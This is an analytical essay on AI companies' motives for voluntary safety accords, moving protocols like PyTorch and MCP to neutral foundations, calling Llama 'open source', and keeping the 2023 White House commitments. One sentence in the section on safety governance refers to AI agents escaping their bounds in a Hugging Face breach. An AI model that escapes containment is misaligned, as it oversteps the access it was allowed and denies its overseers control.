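After the draft order for a federal body stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept planning a standards body and then signed the accord. They had also wanted the government to oversee the standards body. This suggests they wanted more than to avoid binding federal rules, because a company with only that motive should volunteer less when such rules become less likely.

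The six companies didn't all sign for the same reason, and the forestalling explanation fits Meta and Nvidia better. Their chief executives had publicly opposed the federal body, and both companies then signed a text with no penalties and no regulator. A company that wanted to give legislators something milder to support would do the same. Alternatively, they might have signed to avoid the embarrassment of refusing the president in front of their competitors.

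The stalled order may also have reduced the regulatory threat less than it seems. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a costly federal rule falls from 40% to 10%, while the chance of an equally costly rule from states, courts or other governments rises from 30% to 50%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one such rule falls only from 58% to 55%, and a company that wants to forestall regulation has almost as much reason to volunteer as before.

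However, volunteering would have to make those other rules less likely, and the accord has no legal force over any state or court. OpenAI's agreements could help a little in Florida, where the state asked for outside oversight. They did not prevent California's lawsuit, and Australia announced binding rules six weeks after the accord. Companies may still have been trying to forestall regulation, even if they failed. But some government is always considering a rule for AI, so an explanation that can cite any such rule is hard to refute.

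A wish to shape regulation better explains why the three laboratories took part. The White House had reportedly told them to agree on standards before it would do more, so writing standards was the way to get the government involved again. The accord's signatories also expected that legislators might later turn its steps into law. A company that expected this would want legislators to be able to copy its own definitions of an audit and a frontier model. OpenAI wanted any such rules to cover its competitors too. Responding to Florida, a spokesman said that the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

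The companies' shared reputation explains the timing at least as well. Four competitors admitted similar failures within a few weeks, and the public could hardly tell which of them was careful. After the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology. Yet none of the four layers requires a company to show the public what its auditors find. OpenAI's evaluator agreements fit the trust explanation better, because they include plans for public reports.

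There are also signs that some people at OpenAI were afraid of what they were building. OpenAI said that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work was its own researchers, who gain little from publicity. The company also paused the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which must have been expensive for a company in a race. But the pause had some legal use, since OpenAI's spokesman cited it in answer to Florida's request for a court order.

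## Developer trust and the transfer of AI protocols to neutral foundations

The accord and the evaluator agreements of autumn 2026 dealt with what AI models might do. Developers who build on those models also worry that an AI company might raise its prices, retire a model or stop supporting a connection after they have built their products around it.

### What a developer risks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product costs a developer 70 to build and will be worth 100, but becomes worthless if the AI company changes its terms. If the chance of a change is 20%, the product is worth 80 on average, so the developer builds it. If the chance is 40%, the product is worth only 60 on average, so the developer does something else. Building pays only if the chance is below 30%. The company also loses when developers stay away, even if it never meant to change its terms.

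The company could also take part of the product's value instead of destroying it. Once the developer has spent the 70, it will keep selling the product as long as doing so earns it anything. The company could then demand a fee of 60, and the developer would pay it and keep 40. Economists call this hold-up. A promise not to do this is worth little if the company can later withdraw it.

Transferring a technology to a neutral foundation is more convincing than a promise because the company gives up some of its power to make changes alone. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a product that relies on a company's protocol and model. There is a 20% chance that the protocol will change to the developer's disadvantage, and a separate 20% chance that the model's price or access terms will. The chance of at least one harmful change is 36%, which is too high for the developer to build. If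 a foundation cuts the risk from the protocol to 5%, the combined chance falls to 24%, and building is worthwhile.

But the company still controls its models, their prices and who may use them. If the risk from these alone were 30% or more, moving the protocol to a foundation could not make the product worth building. For example, when the US government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models in June 2026, an open protocol could not have restored that access.

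A shared protocol can still reduce the developer's loss from a change by making it easier to switch to another company's model. If the developer could save 40 of the product's value by switching, the product would be worth building as long as the chance of a change was below 50%.

### What developer surveys measure

The best-known figures on developers' trust in AI come from the annual user survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools' output and 33% trusted it. Stack Overflow's blog post about the same survey, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), gives a different figure for trust, 29%, down from 40%.

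The blog post probably counts only people who "somewhat" trusted the output, not those who "highly" trusted it. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 40.3% chose "somewhat trust" and 2.7% chose "highly trust". A year later the shares were 29.6% and 3.1%. Without the decimals, the "somewhat trust" shares are 40% and 29%. The combined share fell from 43% to 33%, which is the better comparison.

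Stack Overflow published its next survey on 6 October 2026. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily check its work, but only 6.6% would trust it for important decisions. Because these answers describe when people trust AI rather than how much, they don't show whether trust has changed since 2025. The 30,903 valid responses came from volunteers in 169 countries, whom Stack Overflow recruited largely through its own site, blog and mailing list. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it presents itself as a source of human-verified answers.

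These figures all measure trust in the output of AI tools, not trust in the companies. None of the AI questions in the 2025 survey covered whether respondents expected AI companies to keep their interfaces and terms stable. The closest was a question about AI agents, in which 81% of respondents said they were concerned about the security and privacy of their data. Privacy depends on both how the company behaves and whether the tool is secure.

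According to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026), about three-quarters of respondents to the 2026 survey used Anthropic's models, and about as many used OpenAI's. But 49% wanted to use Anthropic's in 2027, compared with 32% for OpenAI's. This gap could reflect trust in the companies, but developers may prefer the code that Anthropic's models write. What developers choose to build on is better evidence of trust, because they lose time and money if they choose the wrong technology.

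### How developers respond to a change of licence

In 2021 the company behind Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, changed its licensing terms. The economists Haese and Peukert write that the change split the software's community and led others to build separately maintained versions, called forks. The best-known fork, OpenSearch, now belongs to the Linux Foundation.

HashiCorp made a similar change in August 2023 to Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computing. Its new licence stopped competitors from building rival commercial products on later versions. Several companies that depended on Terraform copied the last open version and continued it as OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation began hosting OpenTofu the following month. Redis, a database company, restricted its licence in March 2024. About a week later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon,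 Google and Oracle. Redis began offering an open-source licence again in May 2025.

These companies could change the terms only for new versions, so outsiders could keep using and improving the old ones. A fork therefore saves part of what developers have invested. The people who made these forks also put them in a foundation, presumably because they had just seen that an open licence doesn't stop a single owner from changing the licence for the next version.

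However, the forks don't show that ordinary programmers were equally upset. Cloud providers and direct competitors led much of the work. They had the most to lose, because the new licences restricted their businesses in particular, and they could afford to maintain a fork. Developers who depend on a closed AI model can't fork it, because it runs only on its owner's computers.

### PyTorch's move from Meta to a foundation

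PyTorch, a software framework for building and training neural networks, is the best-studied case of a company giving up control of an AI technology. Meta created it and released it as open source, then transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) promised that a diverse board would make decisions openly. The first board included Meta, Amazon, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

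*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) uses PyTorch's transfer to study how control affects outside companies' willingness to contribute. Anyone could already use and modify PyTorch for free, so the transfer changed who controlled its development but not who had access to it.

They expected the change to matter most to chip makers. Chip makers have to write code that makes PyTorch run well on their chips, and that code is useless if PyTorch drops support for those chips. Before 2022, Meta could have made that decision alone. Cloud providers and app developers are less exposed because they mostly depend on PyTorch's general interface, which so many people use that it is unlikely to change much.

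Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and recorded the months in which each one changed the code. They treated April to September 2022 as a separate transition period because a few companies had heard about the plan before the public announcement. The table below gives the average chance that a contributor changed the code in a given month, calculated from their regression estimates.

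| Contributor's employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | After September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other outside companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Chip makers' participation roughly doubled after the transfer. Yue and Nagle describe the increase as 47%, but they divided by the later level instead of the earlier one. Cloud providers and app developers did not contribute more. For outside companies as a whole, the increase was not statistically significant.

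The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could also have made chip makers more interested in working on AI software. To check this, Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar framework that Google continued to control. Chip makers did not increase their contributions to TensorFlow relative to other companies. This isn't a perfect control, because PyTorch was winning users from TensorFlow, which gave chip makers good reason to favor it. But their contributions to PyTorch had risen before ChatGPT came out, which supports the idea that the transfer had an effect.

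Fear of hold-up explains the chip makers' increased contributions better than a duty they accepted as board members. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of software donations, notes that the foundation expected its members to support PyTorch's growth. But Amazon and Microsoft joined the board at the same time as the chip makers, and cloud providers as a group didn't increase their contributions.

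Meta had written over 70% of the changes to PyTorch, but its employees' participation dropped sharply after the transfer was announced, and many experienced contributors left the project. Total participation therefore rose only slightly. A company that gives up control has less reason to keep investing, so moving a project to a foundation can increase outsiders' trust while reducing the founding company's effort. Nagle's research laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, although he and Yue say the foundation had no role in the study. The small overall gain they found is not especially flattering to the foundation.

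Meta kept much of its control after the transfer. The new board took charge of business matters such as funding and events, and Meta said that technical governance would remain separate and unchanged. As of July 2024, only Meta employees could add finished changes to the main code, because Meta ran its own products directly from it. Chip makers still contributed more than before. They may have felt safe enough because they could complain to the board, and the Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that companies did bring it concerns about chip support.

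Outside companies sometimes contribute to projects that have no neutral owner. Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects and found that outside contributions rose after a new company began contributing, even in projects that another company led. Companies may choose projects that are already growing, so their arrival isn't necessarily the cause. Still, neutral control seems to matter mostly to contributors whom the owner could seriously harm.

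### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside data and tools. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard way to give coding agents instructions about a software project. The payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for running agents.

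The founders talked mainly about openness and reliability. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said the donation would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven". OpenAI's Nick Cooper said developers and businesses needed "trustworthy infrastructure". Their supporters spoke more directly about the risk developers face. Amazon's Swami Sivasubramanian said a neutral home meant developers could "invest confidently" in the protocol, and Cloudflare's Dane Knecht said open standards let people build "without the fear of vendor lock-in".

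These statements fit the explanation that the companies wanted developers' trust, but the timing complicates it. MCP had been open source since November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers by the time of the donation, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. So Anthropic's control hadn't deterred many developers, or even its largest rivals. The donation may have mattered more for keeping them than for attracting them, since a competitor that depends on a protocol has more to fear from the protocol's owner as it becomes harder to replace the protocol.

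Anthropic also had a commercial reason to give MCP away. Every tool that works with the protocol can work with Anthropic's models, so Anthropic gains when more people use MCP, even if it earns nothing from the protocol itself. Meta benefited similarly from PyTorch. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) notes that Mark Zuckerberg has spoken publicly about outside developers' improvements to PyTorch. Such a company wants developers' trust because it helps make the company's own products more useful.

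The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid $350,000 for the most influential level of membership, which gives them a say in the foundation's strategy, its budget and which new projects it accepts. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but it would be a lot for an independent developer, who has as much reason as Google to care about a harmful change to a protocol.

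Paying for membership doesn't let a company decide what goes into the protocol. Anthropic said MCP's governance would "remain unchanged", with the project's existing maintainers still in charge. Anthropic gave a foundation authority over money and strategy but left technical decisions with the people who already made them, an arrangement also used for PyTorch. This protects the project from a board of large companies that might want to shape it around their own products. It also means the donation did not immediately reduce whatever influence Anthropic had through the maintainers.

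The Agentic AI Foundation grew quickly in 2026. It started with 49 members and later announced 97 more, along with a new chair of its governing board, David Nalley. It also organised a conference on MCP in New York that April. The growth shows that companies want to join, but their motive could be publicity or early information. A study like Yue and Nagle's could show whether outside companies began to contribute more to MCP itself after December 2025, and whether any increase came from those most exposed to hold-up.

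### Whether regulation played a part

Little evidence suggests that regulation caused either transfer. None of the executives quoted in the announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation mentioned AI laws. Shawn Edwards of Bloomberg came closest, saying that the protocol could help developers meet the requirements of regulated financial services, which Bloomberg's customers already had to follow.

Meta's decision is even harder to attribute to AI regulation. Yue and Nagle learned from people at the PyTorch Foundation that Meta had discussed the transfer with the Linux Foundation for more than two years. The talks therefore began before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and about three years before the first White House pledge.

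The new laws that AI companies faced in California and Europe by December 2025 are an unlikely explanation for the Agentic AI Foundation. Those laws concern what developers of powerful models disclose and how they manage risks. Handing a connecting protocol to a foundation would not satisfy any of those duties, and it would be unlikely to persuade legislators to drop them.

Competition law is a more plausible concern. Haese and Peukert argue that competition authorities should treat shared open infrastructure as a possible source of market power. A company that owned the standard way to connect AI agents to other software could attract their attention, and might avoid it by giving the standard to a foundation. Haese and Peukert also warn that companies sometimes release code to "deflect liability or preempt scrutiny". Their warning is a reason to look for this motive in future transfers,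 but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic or Meta had it.

The companies may still cite these foundations in later arguments about regulation. An executive could tell a legislator that competitors already govern part of the technology together. If the companies' lobbyists began to say this while a legislature was considering a bill, it would show that the foundation had become useful for preventing a law, even if the companies had founded it for another reason.

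### Technical governance and safety governance

Such an argument would mislead if it implied that the foundation makes AI models safe. The foundation doesn't decide how a company trains or tests a model, or whether the model is ready for release. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development less than three months after it donated MCP, and the donation gave nobody outside the company a say in that decision.

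Some technical standards affect safety. A protocol that connects agents to other software can include security checks. Anthropic says the version of MCP released in November 2025 added a server identity feature, which could help users know what an agent is connecting to. But these checks work only when agents use the protocol, so they couldn't prevent another escape like the one behind the Hugging Face breach if the agents found a different way out.

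Companies also have stronger reasons to keep promises about interfaces than promises about safety. If a company breaks an interface, its customers' software stops working and they notice immediately. They may also be able to switch to an alternative, as Redis found when large companies backed a fork of its database. But a company can quietly skip a safety test without affecting how well its customers' software works. A foundation for safety rules would therefore need auditors who can look inside the companies and publish what they find, which a protocol foundation can largely do without.

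## Openwashing and whom the “open source” label is meant to persuade

Calling an AI model "open source" can win a company some of the same goodwill as handing a protocol to a neutral foundation, while the company keeps control and needs no one's approval to use the label. Openwashing means calling a product open or open source while withholding what people normally think the label requires.

The label "open source" has a fairly settled meaning for ordinary software. Anyone can read the source code, and the licence lets them use, change and share it. An AI model has more parts. Users need its weights, the numbers that training produces, to run it. Its training data include the text or images it first learned from, and usually a further set of examples and human ratings that taught it to follow instructions. The other parts are the training code, the documentation and the licence.

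If a company releases only a model's weights, people can download the model, run it and adapt it. But they can't tell from the weights whether the company trained it on pirated books, and they can't rebuild it without the training data and code. A programmer who hears that such a model is "open source" may well assume that the data and code are available too.

### What Meta releases with Llama

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, found that Meta probably made the strongest claims to the "open source" label. They compared Meta's Llama 2 with BloomZ, a model from the BigScience research collaboration.

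| Part | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Available after the user fills in a form |
| Training code | Released and documented | Withheld; Meta shared only scripts for running the model |
| Data for initial training | Documented in detail | Described only as a new mix of publicly available data |
| Data for instruction training | Named and documented | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
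| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None known |
| Licence | Standard open-source licence for the code; limits on harmful uses of the weights | Meta's own licence |

They found Llama 3 no more open than Llama 2. Meta's licence also restricts who can use the models. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, which Meta may grant "in its sole discretion", according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms. Llama 3's terms also forbid developers from using its output to improve a competing language model. Meta says people living in the European Union may not use the multimodal Llama models for their own purposes, but may use products that contain them.

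The very few companies with 700 million users include Meta's main rivals. When Llama 2 came out, Fortune (2023) remarked that Meta seemed to have taken competition into account.

Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology body OpenUK, says Llama isn't open source under any definition, because anyone must be able to use open source software for any purpose. BloomZ would also fail that standard, since its licence forbids some harmful uses, but Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think it has a substantial claim to the "open source" label.

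### Scores for openness

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse started an online ranking of chat models in July 2023. For the 2024 paper, they examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. They scored each system on 14 features, giving one point for open, half a point for partly open and nothing for closed.

A few systems came close to full openness, including BloomZ and the OLMo model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, developers released the weights and little else, and some of these models were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed reference. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere ranked low. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data.

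The total score can hide what a model lacks. A developer could withhold both sets of training data and the data sheet describing them and still score 11 out of 14. Someone worried about copyright would learn more from the separate scores.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that many companies withhold data to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny. Their scores record what the companies withhold but can't establish the motive. Fear of lawsuits is plausible, because disclosure can expose legal problems. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion were unusually open about their data, which let outside auditors find such problems, along with deeply troubling content.

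Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) have since expanded the ranking into the European Open Source AI Index, which scores 15 features. The edition of 27 August 2026 lists 123 systems in its text category, apparently ordered from most to least open.

| System | Developer | Place |
|---|---|---|
| YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence | 1 |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 2 |
| OLMo | Ai2 | 4 |
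| MobileLLM | Meta | 17 |
| BERT | Google | 31 |
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 86 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 96 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 118 |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 122 |
| Lumo | Proton | 123 |

Long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests many ties, so small differences in rank mean little. But the gap between Meta's two models is large enough to matter. Meta was much more open with MobileLLM, a model with fewer than a billion weights, than with the far larger Llama 4. So Meta knows how to release a fairly open model, but seems to choose not to when the model matters more to its business.

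Artificial Analysis (2025) also ranked OLMo first on its separate openness index, with a score of 89. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, so a large commercial company can do fairly well on such a measure.

### Whether openness is a matter of degree

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. Under this definition, a model either is open source or isn't, and it qualifies only if people are free to use, study, modify and share it. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* reports that the draft definition required weights, source code and enough information about the training data for others to replicate the model.

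The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a post on the Initiative's own forum, juliaferraioli objected that a description of the data doesn't let an outsider remove a faulty part and retrain the model. But a developer that trains a model on hospital records can't lawfully publish them, so requiring the data would exclude some models whose developers have nothing to hide.

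Meta objects to any yes-or-no definition of open source. It argues that large language models are so expensive and complex that developers need a spectrum of openness and should decide how to release their models. It also says that few models meet the Initiative's definition and that none of those is among the most capable.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse agree that openness comes in degrees, and they warn that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists a single target. But they want people to report how open each model is, whereas Meta uses the strongest label for a model that is open in only a few respects.

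Meta's argument has some merit, because a stricter definition of "open source" could lead a company to release less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label is worth 25 to a company in goodwill. Releasing a model's weights costs the company 10 in lost sales, and releasing the training data costs another 30 in lawsuits. If the weights alone earn the label, the company gains 15 by releasing them. If the label also requires the data, the company loses 15 by releasing both and 10 by releasing only the weights, so it releases neither.

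A more modest label could solve this problem. If being known as "open weight" is worth 15, the company releases the weights and gains 5 without misleading anyone. DataEthics reports that Mistral switched to "open weight" while Meta kept "open source". Mistral went on releasing weights, so the stronger label doesn't seem necessary.

### What open-source models escape under the AI Act

The AI Act gives companies a legal reason to want open-source status. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

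The Act doesn't define open source, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) noted, so the Commission published guidelines in 2025 explaining how it interprets the term. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that imposes extra conditions on companies above a certain number of users. The developer may sell optional support and forbid seriously dangerous uses, as long as those restrictions are proportionate. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

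| Requirement | AI Act exemption | Open Source Initiative | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Yes | Yes | Released under Meta's terms |
| Training code | No | Yes | Withheld |
| Information about training data | A public summary, which all providers owe | Enough to replicate the model | Very little |
| Free use by companies of any size | Yes | Yes | Not above 700 million users |

A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, however open it is. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

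As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it could qualify for the exemption. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same data would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ and presumably would not qualify. The exemption is therefore most useful to developers of small and medium-sized models.

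This makes the exemption a poor explanation for Meta's use of the label. Officials have to look at the licence, so calling Llama open source in a blog post doesn't help Meta qualify, and the licence's user limit appears to disqualify Llama. A company that badly wanted the exemption would have removed that limit, and would have had little reason to keep its multimodal models from people in the EU, the only market where the exemption applies.

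Meta may instead have hoped to influence the people who write and interpret laws. The Decoder reports that Kai Zenner, a policy adviser at the European Parliament, thought the Act contained conflicting definitions of open source. Until the Commission issued its guidelines, a company could benefit from getting officials used to a loose definition of the term. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, accused Mark Zuckerberg of "really bullying the industry to follow his lead". The guidelines rejected Meta's kind of licence but did not require developers to release training data, so Meta got only part of what it might have wanted.

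Governments are also giving the label more value. In OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), Sachiko Muto of Open Forum Europe describes an open-source strategy that the European Commission published in June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) lists possible advantages for open models under American copyright and privacy law. Atkinson used to be a lawyer at Ai2, so his scepticism about special treatment for open models goes against his former employer's interests.

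### Developers were the earlier audience

Companies called AI models open source before any government rewarded them for it. On 2 November 2018, more than two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Google researchers announced in *Open Sourcing BERT* that they had "open sourced" a language model called BERT (Devlin and Chang, 2018). They said the release included trained models and training code, and that anyone could use it to train an advanced question-answering system in about 30 minutes on a Cloud TPU, a chip that Google rents to customers. They were addressing researchers and developers, some of whom might become customers.

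Liesenfeld (2025) calls Google's BERT model the "original sin" of openwashing because Google never fully clarified what data it had used to train it. Google named English Wikipedia and a collection of self-published novels, but the collection is no longer available. Liesenfeld says that using the novels for AI training violated the publisher's terms.

His criticism of the missing data is fair, but calling BERT openwashed judges it by a later standard. Google released the weights under a standard open-source licence, and BERT still ranks well above Llama 4 in the index that Liesenfeld helps to run. BERT is therefore strong evidence that the label was useful with developers before there was an AI law to avoid, though it does little to show that Google meant to deceive them.

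Llama 2 is a less clear case. Meta called it open source in July 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating the Act. Meta could have been addressing both developers and legislators.

*One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, by Paris, Guo and Moon, reviews what companies gain from openness. It can improve a company's reputation and help its technology become an industry standard. Outsiders may improve the technology for free, and new employees may already know how to use it. A company that releases only weights can still get wide adoption, but it will get less help with the model itself, because outsiders can't correct training code or data they haven't seen.

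Paris and colleagues also studied 223 newspaper articles about open AI, published in the United States, France and China between 2020 and March 2025. Only 16 appeared before June 2023, so newspaper readers are very unlikely to have been the main audience for the earlier labels. Coverage then grew quickly and often used the terms inaccurately. By the time of Llama 2, a company could also expect the label to reach the public.

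Proton, a Swiss company known for private email, used the label to appeal for ordinary users' trust. It advertised its assistant Lumo as fully open source "so anyone can verify that it's private and secure" (Dingemanse, 2025). However, users can't verify from published code what a company does with data on its own servers, and Lumo comes last in the index.

### The dispute over the Linux Foundation's research

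In 2025 Meta sponsored a Linux Foundation study of the benefits of open-source AI. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* reports the study's finding that organisations using closed models could expect to spend about three and a half times as much on software. Meta's website presented the study as evidence that "open source AI models, like Llama" were driving growth, innovation and competition.

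Brock complained that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged that Llama isn't open source. She said she wasn't surprised that the Open Source Initiative was accusing the Linux Foundation of supporting openwashing. She also argued that the label now matters to society because the EU bases legal exceptions on it.

The finding about costs could be right even if the "open source" label is wrong, since most companies can use Llama for free. The stronger complaint is that Meta could use the Foundation's name to present its own marketing claim as the finding of an independent body. Unlike a company that transfers a project to the Foundation, Meta gave up no control by paying for research. The emphasis on savings suggests that Meta was addressing business customers, while arguments about growth and competition also appeal to legislators.

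The Foundation has also worked against openwashing. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse credit it with a framework for grading the openness of models, which resembles their own. Brockmeier (2026), in *MOT*, describes a tool that applies this framework to help people recognize misleading claims.

### What open weights are worth

Even some of Meta's critics value Llama. Ali Farhadi, who leads Ai2, and Brock both called the Llama models a step in the right direction, though Farhadi added that "they are just not open source."

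People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using that version even if its maker loses interest. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point out that many research teams could no longer reproduce their work after OpenAI retired the closed davinci models they had relied on. Atkinson adds that open models let researchers run controlled experiments and study a model's inner workings, and let users keep their data private.

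Developers can also build something more open on top of the weights. Ai2 based one version of its Tülu model on Llama 3.1. Tülu ranks 33rd in the European index, while Llama 3.1 ranks 89th. Ai2 could document its own training methods in detail, although it couldn't reveal data that Meta had kept secret.

Some of the claimed benefits are less certain. Paris and colleagues note that independent auditors may not be able to afford to examine a large model even if they have all its parts. A developer also can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, even if people start using the model for fraud or cyberattacks.

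Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worry that well-funded companies are taking attention and money away from developers who release everything. A funder who believes that Llama is already open source may see little reason to pay for another fully open model like OLMo. Meta could reduce that harm by calling Llama "open weight", which wouldn't change what users can do with it.

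## Whether AI companies keep their commitments and transparency claims

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see which parts its developer left out. It is much harder to find out whether a company has kept a safety promise, because most of the work happens inside the company. How easy a company makes it for outsiders to check is therefore some evidence of why it made the promise.

A company that wants only a favourable announcement has it by the day it signs, and has no reason to spend money on keeping the promise unless somebody is likely to check. If a company wants informed trust, meaning trust from people who have looked at the evidence, it must keep the promise after signing and let outsiders check, including some who may publish bad news.

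Whether a company keeps its promises is limited evidence of its motives. A sincere company can fail because the promise turns out to be too hard, as Anthropic found with protection against the most capable state hackers. A cynical company can comply if the promise is easy to keep or describes what it already does. A company that fears the technology might also take every precaution it promised but see no reason to tell the public. Compliance is therefore the best evidence of motive when a company keeps a demanding promise or breaks an easy one.

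### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues assessed how well 16 companies had kept the White House commitments of 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company scored one point on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers searched for these documents by hand and with an AI search tool. They excluded leaks and news reports, and counted only what they could find by the end of 2024.

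Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies said they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Only Google and Inflection earned the point for this commitment, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

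| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
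| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% or 50% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The study's text lists Adobe at 37%, but its reported averages are consistent only with a score of 50% for Adobe. Apple's low score may be partly because it signed less than six months before the search ended, while the others signed more than 15 months before.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks, which may have helped its members comply, but they are also large developers with the staff to write long safety documents. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. If so, a company may have scored high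 because it promised what it was already doing.

Scores also varied greatly between commitments. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images so people can tell where they came from, averaging 92%. However, half of them didn't make models that produce audio or images, and they got the points anyway. The other eight averaged 84%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. (The study also gives 22.9%, which must be an error. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21%.) Companies have a good reason to disclose little about this, because details of their defences could help a thief. But for each of the three measures the researchers looked for, at least one company disclosed something, so the others could probably have said more.

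The next-lowest average score, 34%, was for the promise to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by offering rewards. Eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a worse excuse here than for the lowest score, because people won't report flaws in response to a reward they haven't heard of. A company that doesn't publicise its reward has probably not kept the promise in any useful sense.

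All 16 companies described what their models can do, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. The companies were most forthcoming where disclosure also advertised their products, as one would expect if many of them cared more about good publicity than about informed trust.

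These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise privately got zero for it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, which means a zero on the others doesn't prove a breach. The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

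Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the pledge. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The researchers recommend that in future each company publish a report within six months of signing on what it has done about each commitment. The 2023 signatories could have done this voluntarily, and a company that wanted credit for costly work would have had good reason to.

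### Transparency scores over three years

Companies also make general claims to be transparent, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index tests. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, covering the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. The researchers hoped the index would encourage companies to share more, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which presented the first edition.

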